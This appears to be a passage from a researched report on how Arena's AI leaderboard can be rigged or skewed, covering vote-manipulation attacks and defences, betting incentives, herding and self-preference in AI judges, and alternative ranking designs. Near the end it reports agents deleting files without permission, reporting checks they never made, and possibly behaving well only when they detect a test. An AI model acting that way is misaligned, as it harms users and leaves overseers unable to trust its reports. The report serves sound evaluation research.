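Fleisig and colleagues tried a different remedy, giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. This resembles Nauru's version of the Borda count. Researchers found strategic voting and nomination much less effective there than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary version. On the Arena data, the remedy cut the largest gain from added models from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

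### What protects the real ranking

When these studies began, Arena already used bot detection, limited how many votes one internet address could cast in a day, looked for unusual voters, and discarded votes when a reply revealed the model's name. Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on further measures, including logins and another bot check.

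They describe the cost of an attack as

total cost = accounts × cost per account + actions × cost per action + cost of the program that recognises the model

With no defences, the first two terms are close to zero, and the program cost about $440. A limit on each account's activity raises the first term. If Arena allowed 100 battles per account, the move from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. Requiring a phone number or an existing social media account to log in would make each account more expensive. Honest visitors usually have one or the other already, but some may behave differently or leave if they can't vote anonymously.

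Discarding repeated prompts could raise the cost further. An attacker who had to train the program on a new prompt for each battle would pay about $2.20 each time, or about $450,000 for 206,000 battles. But Min and colleagues' program still worked on prompts it had not been trained on, so a better-designed attack could avoid much of this expense.

Arena can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. This works against an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent, but less well against one who checks the public ranking and votes for the higher-ranked model, as most honest voters would. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest showing visitors slightly altered scores, which would expose anyone who used them to vote. But larger alterations make the ranking less accurate for ordinary readers.

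Min and colleagues tested other ways to catch dishonest voters. Suspending accounts that kept giving the same response removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying the votes. A statistical test caught more complex attacks, but once about a fifth of the attacker's votes were honest, it caught only about 20% of those attacks, and they lost less than 15% of their effect.

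They also tried discarding every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning had lost. Even with this filter, rigging every battle moved a model up six or seven places. The filter would also discard many honest votes, because a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose three battles in ten.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that no defence can stop someone who pays enough real people to vote. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could earn from it.

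Nobody outside Arena has measured how many dishonest votes would get past its defences, because researchers had good ethical reasons not to rig the real ranking. All the gains above come from offline simulations, which leave out bot checks, account limits and any votes that Arena would have discarded. The two large simulations used votes from 2024 or earlier, and the smaller ones used 55,000 to 100,000 votes.

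Two tests suggest that automated programs could vote on Arena. On October 13, 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program that got past both bot checks, sent 100 prompts and voted, choosing only ties to avoid disturbing the ranking. The program that Singh and colleagues used for their audit a few months later also voted. Neither test shows whether Arena counted the votes, since it can accept a vote on the page and discard it afterwards, or whether it would have noticed thousands of votes that all favoured one model.

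In the January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena said that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking, though its methods could have missed some.

### Bets on first place

Bettors, as well as developers, could profit from a false first place. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on future events, and some of those bets depend on Arena. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Google have the top AI model on March 31* records $936,000 of trading by 2,210 people in one such market in 2025. Trading in a 2026 market on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had reached $1.96 million, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will Meta have the top AI model on February 28*. These totals count every trade, so they exceed what any one person could have won.

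Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* gives the rules of a 2026 prediction market that depended on Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on that day. If two models shared a rank, the one with the higher unrounded score won. Arena's margins of error didn't count, so a lead of a fraction of a point could decide who got paid. Near the top of the ranking, a few well-placed votes could be enough to reverse such a lead.

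The security company Castle points out that an attacker doesn't need to be certain of winning. Suppose a share costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a particular company leads. A trader who buys 25,000 shares for $5,000 and raises that company's chance of leading from 20% to 70% adds $12,500 to the expected payout. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on its cost and the size of the market. The June 20 market had only $8,000 of trading, too little to pay for a serious campaign.

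A fixed deadline also helps the attacker, because dishonest votes only have to escape removal until then. Something similar seems to have happened on Spotify's music chart in June 2026. Daily plays of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" rose 70% overnight, taking it to first place in the United States, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026). Kalshi was taking bets on which artists would have a number one that month, and Castle reports that traders had put Todd's chance at about 2.5%.

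Spotify then removed more than 500,000 plays as artificial, and the song dropped to fourth. Gil (2026) reports in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* that Kalshi had already paid out based on the original chart. Kalshi said it was investigating. There is no definitive evidence that traders were behind the artificial plays, and Castle found none that Todd or his team were involved.

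The case shows that a payout can come before a correction, but Arena would be harder to manipulate than a count of plays. A program can play a chosen song as often as the site allows, while on Arena it has to wait for the right model to appear and then recognise it, or else rig a much larger number of other battles.

A suspiciously good bet on AI models doesn't have to involve rigging. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made more than $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by a certain date. Inside knowledge could explain those profits. It could also help someone bet on Arena's ranking, because developers see the scores of their private variants before the public does.

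The one known claim of rigging Arena for profit came from a Reddit user in late 2024 or 2025, when the site was called LMArena. The user described casting votes with a script and betting on the result. People who replied to the post put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. They also quoted the user's suspicion that companies such as Google were doing the same. An account speaking for Google denied this.

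Arena disputed the story. It said a simple script would not get past its defences and that attackers may not notice when it filters out their votes. The post later disappeared, and one commenter said Arena had requested its removal. Other commenters noted that Arena had described its defences in general but had not said it had found and discarded these particular votes.

The claim is unconfirmed. Even if Arena counted every dishonest vote, the favoured model might have led anyway, so winning the bets doesn't show that the votes changed the ranking. Arena could test this by identifying the votes and recalculating that day's ranking without them, but no such calculation appears to be public.

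## Do AI judges follow the crowd more than people do?

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. When recent AI judges had to pick the better of two answers, they mostly ignored what a majority supposedly preferred. But AI agents followed the crowd more than people did when researchers repeated the Music Lab experiment with them.

Many evaluations now use AI judges because human judges are slow and expensive. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* notes that human review of thousands of medical scenarios would take too much time and money. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid $7.28 for 1,000 comparisons by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $0.31 for 1,000 by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. AI agents also work in groups, where one agent may read another's verdict before giving its own. This could start an information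 cascade.

### Music Lab with AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues replaced Music Lab's visitors with 168,480 AI agents running on 13 models. They made 48 new songs with an AI music generator, so the models' training data was unlikely to include anything about them, and showed the agents only titles and lyrics. They assigned each agent an age, gender, country and taste in music. Each agent chose four of the 48 titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

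For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. Another 5,760 agents, in eight separate worlds, saw the songs in random order, with how often earlier agents in their world had recommended each one. A further 5,760, in eight more worlds, also saw the counts, but with the most recommended songs listed first.

The main measure was how far the recommendations in each world diverged from those of the agents who saw no counts:

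D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is song *i*'s share of recommendations in a world with counts, and qᵢ is its share in the world without them. D is zero if the shares are identical. On average, D was about nine times the figure for Music Lab's human visitors when the songs were in random order, and about four times when the most popular came first.

The divergence, D, grows faster than the shift in shares, so nine times the divergence doesn't mean nine times as much copying. Suppose two songs have equal shares when agents choose alone. If visible counts change the split to 60–40, D is 0.02. If they change it to 79–21, D is 0.18, which is nine times as large, but the shift is only about three times as large.

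The gap between agents and people was smaller with the sorted list because sorting affected people more. Sorting raised the agents' average divergence by about 65%, which implies that people's more than tripled. Unlike people, most of the AI models chose about equally from all parts of a list.

### The first 30 agents

Hashemi and colleagues ran the same test on the agents as on Music Lab's visitors. It compared how well the first 30 participants in each world and the songs' independent appeal predicted success. The table gives each predictor's correlation with popularity in the worlds with counts.

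| Population | Appeal, random order | First 30, random order | Appeal, sorted list | First 30, sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted those of the other 690 better than the songs' appeal did for 12 of the 13 models with random order, and for all 13 with the sorted list. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. With the sorted list, the later agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 and 0.118 with the songs' appeal.

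The human figures for the first 30 are probably too low to compare directly with the agents' figures. Thirty Music Lab visitors downloaded only about 33 to 42 songs between them, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations, so the human sample was noisier, which lowers its correlation with later choices. Agents that run on the same model also make similar choices, so the first 30 would partly resemble the rest even without copying. But that can't explain a case like Gemma 3 4B, where later agents matched the first 30 but not the agents that chose alone.

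Most of Music Lab's human worlds moved closer to the independent ranking over time. Some AI worlds did too, but others moved away, and with the sorted list the average change was close to zero. Worlds that already matched the ranking well had little room to improve, but the worlds of many weaker models had plenty. The experiment can't show whether those worlds would have improved with more agents.

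### Stronger models herded less

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less prone to herding. Other models diverged from their independent choices 2.4 times as far as reasoning models did with random order, and 3.2 times as far with the sorted list. With the sorted list, GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding, and it and two other reasoning models produced slightly more predictable results than people did.

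Models with higher scores on a general test of ability also diverged less. The correlation was −0.85 with the sorted list and −0.55 with random order, although the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. The reasoning models were generally the more capable ones, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested reasoning more directly by comparing thinking and non-thinking modes, and found that thinking made judges more resistant to a stated majority and to other biases.

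Newer models can still follow a crowd. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) asked agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol which of 114 economics papers they would read in full. Every agent saw all the titles and abstracts. In one experiment with 200 agents, some randomly chosen papers started with five false selections. Later agents chose those papers 60% of the time and papers without a head start 14% of the time.

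Popularity counts distorted the ranking much less when they were real. Chupilkin compared 500 agents who saw earlier selections with 500 who didn't, and the two groups' rankings of the papers had a correlation of 0.953. Seeing the counts mainly concentrated selections on fewer papers, with about 13 receiving 80% of an average community's selections instead of about 23. The agents all ran on the same model, so the early ones mostly chose papers that the later ones would have liked anyway. False counts do more harm because they can favor papers that none of the agents would have liked.

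### How fair is the comparison with people?

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark, because the two experiments differed in more than their participants. Agents read lyrics instead of listening to songs, recommended songs instead of downloading them, had to choose exactly four, and saw the songs in a list, whereas Music Lab's random layout was a grid. Running the new version with human participants would show how much these differences matter, but nobody has done this.

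Some of the herding came from agents having to choose only four songs by title before reading any lyrics. When they could choose 12, their average divergence with the sorted list fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Each population used only one model, so the results may not apply to a panel of different models.

In another experiment, language models copied others less than people did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a herding experiment that researchers ran first with finance professionals and later with language models. The models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% of the professionals'. When told to maximise profit, the models began to copy when copying was profitable, but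 they still missed most of those opportunities. They also copied more often when it was unprofitable.

One likely reason for the different results is how much each agent knew before seeing what others had done. In the finance experiment, everyone received a private clue about the right choice. It is hard to judge lyrics from a song title, so an agent given 48 titles and a column of counts has more reason to use the counts.

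Some tests can't detect herding. *Bias Cascade* (2026) repeated the random-first-vote experiment with AI readers, using a comment about library opening hours. All the readers up-voted the comment, whether it began with an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. This doesn't show that they judged independently, because an initial up-vote could not have raised the rate above 100%.

Evidence from real sites is harder to interpret. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) studied 12 days of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with public upvote counts. Upvotes had a Gini coefficient of 0.992, meaning a tiny share of accounts received nearly all of them. Accounts that joined early did especially well, but they also had more time to collect upvotes, and the study had no comparison group that couldn't see the counts.

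### Judging two answers

The test by Lukassen and colleagues is closer to a battle on Arena, since each judge read two answers and chose the better one. The researchers added a sentence saying that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They measured the share of verdicts that changed and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the original prompt again. They called a judge biased only if the 95% confidence interval for this difference was entirely above 5 percentage points.

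None of the five language models from 2026 met that standard. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, changed about 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, but the margin of error was too wide to call it biased. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether people would have resisted the majority as well as the models did.

Cheaper AI judges were much easier to sway. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. The typical one cost a thirty-seventh as much as the typical 2026 language model, but the stated majority biased five of the eight. The two adapted from Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. An operator that switched to such judges to save money could therefore bring back a bias that the original model mostly lacked.

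### Is a sentence in a prompt a real crowd?

In that test, researchers wrote a sentence describing a majority, but no crowd had voted. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 social simulations with AI agents, criticises this method. A model that reads "10 others chose A" isn't interacting with anyone, and its response can't change what the others do next.

The audit also repeated an earlier herding experiment in two ways. In the original version, a model read how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, the model had to work out other agents' opinions from their discussion of the question. The odds that a model changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high when it read the counts as after a discussion. This suggests that experiments using written counts may exaggerate how much AI agents follow one another in conversation.

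Models may also recognise the experiment and adjust their answers to fit its purpose. When the auditors showed six leading models the instructions from the simulations, the models identified the purpose 65% of the time, and about 84% of the time for studies of conformity. But identifying the purpose when asked doesn't show that a model did so during the task, or that doing so changed its answer.

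The criticism applies less to the Music Lab repetition. Its counts came from earlier agents' choices, and each recommendation changed what the next agent saw. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts this as indirect interaction. The audit's rules also concern claims about human society and exempt studies of how groups of machines behave. Stating the majority view in the prompt is a realistic test for an AI judge that receives earlier verdicts as text. It can show whether one judge would follow those verdicts, but not whether a group would drift towards the wrong answer.

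### Names and reputations

An AI judge can also follow a model's reputation instead of judging its answer. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* tested this with 30 blog posts written by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The same three models judged the posts when they were labeled with the true model's name, a false name or no name. False names changed the share of "best post" votes by up to 50 percentage points, and ratings of particular qualities by up to 12.

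All three judges tended to favour the Claude label and mark down the Gemini label, which looks more like reputation than self-preference. Claude chose its own posts as best 47% of the time without names, 60% when they were labelled Claude, and 18% when they were labelled Gemini. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names and only 11% with true names. The experiment covered only ten topics, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

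In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept reputation from affecting the scores by not naming any model. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then scored the sets from 1 to 7. The labels read only "your own selection" or "another language model", and were often false. Judges scored the same set 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own, whichever model had actually chosen it.

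Model names had little effect in the medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, in which eight models ranked one another's answers to doctors' questions. Without names, judges placed their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. On a sample of 200 questions, showing the true names reduced this advantage from 1.24 places to 1.15.

These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The medical study compared a judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of the same answer. If a famous name moved an answer up two places in every ranking, that difference would stay the same. The study shows that names did not add to self-preference, but it could have missed an effect of reputation that was common to all the judges, which the blog posts seem to have found.

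The form of the label may matter too. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, while a label such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge can identify itself as that model. The medical judges also compared eight answers, some clearly better than others. Chae and colleagues chose sets that the judge had rated about equally, so a label could more easily affect the choice.

Hiding the names does not always remove self-preference, as the medical study shows. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference in blind scores after adjusting for the quality of each model's choices and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks. But their judges saw only ready-made story ingredients, not any of the models' own writing. The medical answers contained each model's writing, so those judges may have favoured a familiar style or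 their own idea of a good answer.

Shared preferences of this kind can make AI judges agree even when they can't see one another's verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a majority vote among AI judges does not reliably improve accuracy, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, the paper's formula gives a majority accuracy of only 71%.

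## Which designs make early votes matter less?

Early votes have the most influence when later voters can see them, so the simplest remedy is to hide the score for a while. Arena already hides other people's votes during a battle, but it still has to deal with early luck, reputation and who votes first, which hiding scores does less to address.

### Hiding scores at first

A site can hide a score from each person until that person has voted. Wu and Huberman's comparison of two rating platforms suggests that this reduces herding. But people also use scores to decide what to look at. Nobody can try all of Hugging Face's models, so a user who can't see any counts needs some other way to choose.

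The site can instead hide the score from everybody until enough votes are in. In the earlier example of two AI models, where each person's impression is right 60% of the time, hiding the count until 101 people have chosen would cut the chance that the crowd favours the worse model from 31% to 2%. Those 101 people would be right 60% of the time instead of about 69%, so they would make about nine more wrong choices. The next 30 or so visitors would avoid about as many by following the more reliable score.

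A delay doesn't help much when people want different things, as the *Beyond the Stars* experiment found.

Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes is already a delay of this kind. If two new models are 10 points apart, raising the minimum to 3,000 would cut the chance that the weaker one appears ahead from 26% to 13%. But a model that appears in few battles might wait most of a week for its score, and developers want one on launch day. Arena has instead moved toward faster scores with AutoEvals, which are scores it predicts from past votes. Arena says they provide immediate ratings while human votes accumulate.

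### Separate groups of voters

Music Lab measured path dependence by running the same market several times. Arena could do the same with a ranking:

1. Choose 20 new models that are not yet in the public table, and randomly assign users to 16 groups. Each user stays in one group, because one person can cast many votes.
2. Show eight of the groups a ranking based only on their own group's votes. Show the other eight no ranking of these models.
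3. Let each group vote blind until every model has about 3,000 votes, which takes 30,000 battles per group.
4. Calculate separate scores for each group, and measure how much each model's score varies among the eight groups of each type.

With 3,000 votes per model, chance alone should give a model's score a standard deviation of about 6.3 points between groups. Suppose the standard deviation is 6.3 points in the groups without a ranking and 8 points in the groups with one. Path dependence would then account for a standard deviation of √(8² − 6.3²), or about 5 points. A test of this size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large.

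A second comparison would show whether early votes were responsible. It would check whether a model that did better in one group than in the others over its first 300 votes also did better there over the remaining 2,700. Luck in the first 300 votes should not carry over to later ones unless something passes it on. Early and late results could also be linked because the same people may vote in both periods, but the groups without a ranking would show how strong that link is.

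The test would need 480,000 battles, about a month of Arena's text votes at the recent pace. Half the users would see rankings that early luck may have distorted, and some developers would object. Arena could limit the damage by using only the other half's votes for its official scores. Users might also compare their rankings online, which would make the groups less separate.

If the groups agreed, the result would apply only to blind battles under Arena's normal rules. A further version could put each group's early leaders in extra battles, to test whether exposure makes the groups' rankings diverge even when nobody sees a leaderboard.

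### Recruited panels

An open site can't control who votes first, so a company's fans may vote at launch before more typical users arrive. An operator that recruits its voters can decide whom to invite and when, and can weight their votes to correct an unbalanced sample. Suppose people under 35 make up 30% of the public but 70% of a model's early voters. If 60% of the younger voters and 45% of the older ones prefer the model to a rival, it wins 55.5% of the early votes. Weighting the votes to match the public reduces its share to 49.5%, which removes its lead.

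Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, runs a ranking of this type. Prolific's *HUMAINE* describes more than 20,000 participants in 22 demographic groups. According to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), each participant chats with two unnamed models about a topic the participant chooses, and both models receive every message. The participant then compares the models on five dimensions, with ties allowed. Different groups have separate tournaments, and a person in several groups can take part in more than one.

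Prolific reports a 95.6% probability that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall. Age divided participants more than any other demographic trait, and a model's rank could shift substantially between age groups. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. A short chat evidently gives most people little basis for deciding which model to trust.

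Balancing a panel corrects only for the traits the operator measures. Participants may still be better educated or use AI more than other people of the same age and ethnicity. They may also have seen Arena's ranking.

Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI, collects votes for its SEAL Showdown ranking from people who use models for their own purposes and occasionally see a request to compare two replies. These voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), but they get free access to models that would normally cost hundreds of dollars a month. Scale AI says they can skip any vote or opt out completely. That probably reduces careless voting, but people with strong opinions may vote more often as a result.

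Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* describes blind votes and Elo-based scores. If Scale updates the scores after each battle, the order of votes affects them, as it did on Arena in 2023. Joshua Berkowitz, a technology blogger, writes that Showdown also keeps recent data private for 60 days to make gaming harder. The delay makes it harder for a developer to train on the latest votes, or for an attacker to plan with them, but it doesn't reduce herding if the ranking stays up to date.

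Showdown's voters share some of the tastes that led Arena to introduce style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found that they had strong preferences about the length and formatting of replies, and that models with extended thinking did not consistently beat models without it. In November 2025, Scale AI reported that users consistently ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 significantly lower than other models, and it examined thinking effort, task type and evaluation setup as possible explanations. No known study has given the same models to one of these panels and to Arena's visitors at the same time, so nobody can say how much of a difference in rank comes from who voted.

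Both operators have something to sell. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes the company's "diverse, representative pool of verified participants" alongside the ranking, and Showdown advertises Scale's contributors. They therefore have a reason to emphasise the faults of volunteer voting, but no obvious reason to favour a particular model. A data-labelling company may also have customers among the developers it ranks, as Arena does.

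Having many users isn't enough to pay for another arena. Yupp gave people free access to many models and sold evaluations to AI laboratories. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, but announced its closure on March 31, 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

### Choosing pairs for accuracy

An operator can reduce early luck without recruiting anybody by choosing more informative battles. Oyarhoseini and colleagues approximate the uncertainty in model *i*'s strength as

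uncertainty ≈ 1 / Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of battles between models *i* and *j*, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that *i* wins. An even match adds 0.25 to the sum. A match that one model has a 91% chance of winning adds only about 0.08, because the result is more predictable.

The formula also shows why extra battles help new models most. Suppose a leader has 10,000 votes, a newcomer has 1,000, and both face opponents of their own level. Another 3,000 battles would narrow the leader's 95% margin only from 7 points to 6, but the newcomer's from 22 points to 11. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that selecting battles by their estimated effect on uncertainty narrowed a target model's margin with fewer battles than a sampling method like Arena's.

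Pairing models with similar scores also corrects errors caused by early luck. If a newcomer's first votes put it too high, it is paired with stronger opponents and wins fewer than half of its battles, so its score falls.

Direct battles are especially efficient for deciding first place. If two equally matched models each play 1,000 battles against other models of their level, the margin of error on the rating gap between them is about 30 points. If they instead play those 2,000 battles against each other, it is about 15. But direct battles measure only which of the two models voters prefer, and the winner can still do worse than its rival against the other models.

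The drawback is that visitors would see the best models less often and unfamiliar models more often. A model that appears frequently and predictably is also easier to target with dishonest votes.

### Voters who ignore the crowd

There is also a strong case for choosing pairs when voters copy one another. In a second version of Haddadan and Gao's theory, an algorithm picks each pair instead of leaving it to chance. The algorithm compares items with a sample of others and eliminates those that do badly. The number of participants needed then grows more slowly than the number of possible pairs, because voters never compare most of those pairs. But the list of candidates still grows with the number of items.

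The third version removes that limit by adding a very small number of "stubborn" participants, who report their own impression regardless of what others have said. The algorithm uses them only for the comparisons that matter.

Even a crude version of this idea saves a lot of work. In the earlier example with 400 items, counting the crowd's answers narrowed the search to about fifty. Asking 101 independent people about every pair on that shortlist would take about 124,000 answers, compared with about 8.1 million for all 79,800 original pairs.

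On Arena, any honest voter who can't recognise the models already behaves like a stubborn participant. The closest equivalent to adding more such participants would be to recruit people who don't follow AI rankings and have them judge only the leading models. If their results matched those of regular visitors, reputation would be an unlikely explanation for the leaders' scores. But these recruits may be worse at judging difficult answers, while the proofs assume that stubborn participants' impressions are as accurate as anyone else's.

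### Measuring outcomes instead of votes

Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, does without pairwise votes. A user gives an agent a real task, such as fixing a program, and Arena randomly chooses the model that runs it. Arena then estimates each model's effect:

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

If users approve 72% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 65%, its effect is +7 percentage points. Because models are chosen at random, a popular model doesn't get easier tasks or more sympathetic users. The ranking began with five signals.

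| Signal | What counts as a good result | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | Many users may never click |
| Praise vs complaint | More messages praise the work than complain | A friendly agent may attract fewer complaints |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's correction of a mistake | Patient users accept more |
| Bash recovery | The agent needs few further commands after an error | An agent may avoid difficult commands |
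| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | The final work may still be poor |

The first three signals still depend on people's reactions. Random assignment doesn't hide an agent's style, so a user who recognises a famous model may still be more forgiving. Missing clicks could matter more. Suppose two agents each succeed at 70% of tasks, and users click "approve" after half of the successes. They click "disapprove" after half of the first agent's failures, but after only a quarter of the second's because it is more charming. If Arena counts only tasks that users mark, the first agent scores 70% and the second 82%.

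Arena gives recent sessions more weight, so early results, including any that were wrong, matter less over time. If the weight halved every month, for example, a session would count for one-eighth as much after three months. But giving old evidence less weight also widens the margin of error.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on programming tasks, covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models on November 22. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, a far clearer lead than any in the text ranking. On the task completion signal alone, it was second, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its overall lead apparently came from the other signals. The choice and weighting of signals can therefore determine which model ranks first.

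In October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which tests whether agents do what their users intended. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and found agents deleting files without permission and reporting checks they had never made. According to IT之家, the index also counts cases where an agent attributes a statement or fact to the wrong source. Users may not notice such failures, so they could vote for an agent because of a convincing false report. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of this index, unlike in the November text ranking.

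Replacing voters with AI judges introduces the judges' own biases. Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did. If people chose a model's answer 40% of the time, that model would choose it 68% of the time as a judge. Judges also differ in strictness. When Prolific had three models score about 450 transcripts for a separate alignment ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43. Using one judge for every model removes the difference in strictness, but not the judge's preference for its own answers.

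Arena's agent safety ranking, published on December 3, 2026, uses no votes or user reactions. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Other models judged whether the agents had helped. The agents helped in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

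The order in which people vote can't affect a ranking based on a fixed set of requests. However, Arena argued in its October funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested. An agent that detected the sandbox might refuse a request there but carry it out for a real user.
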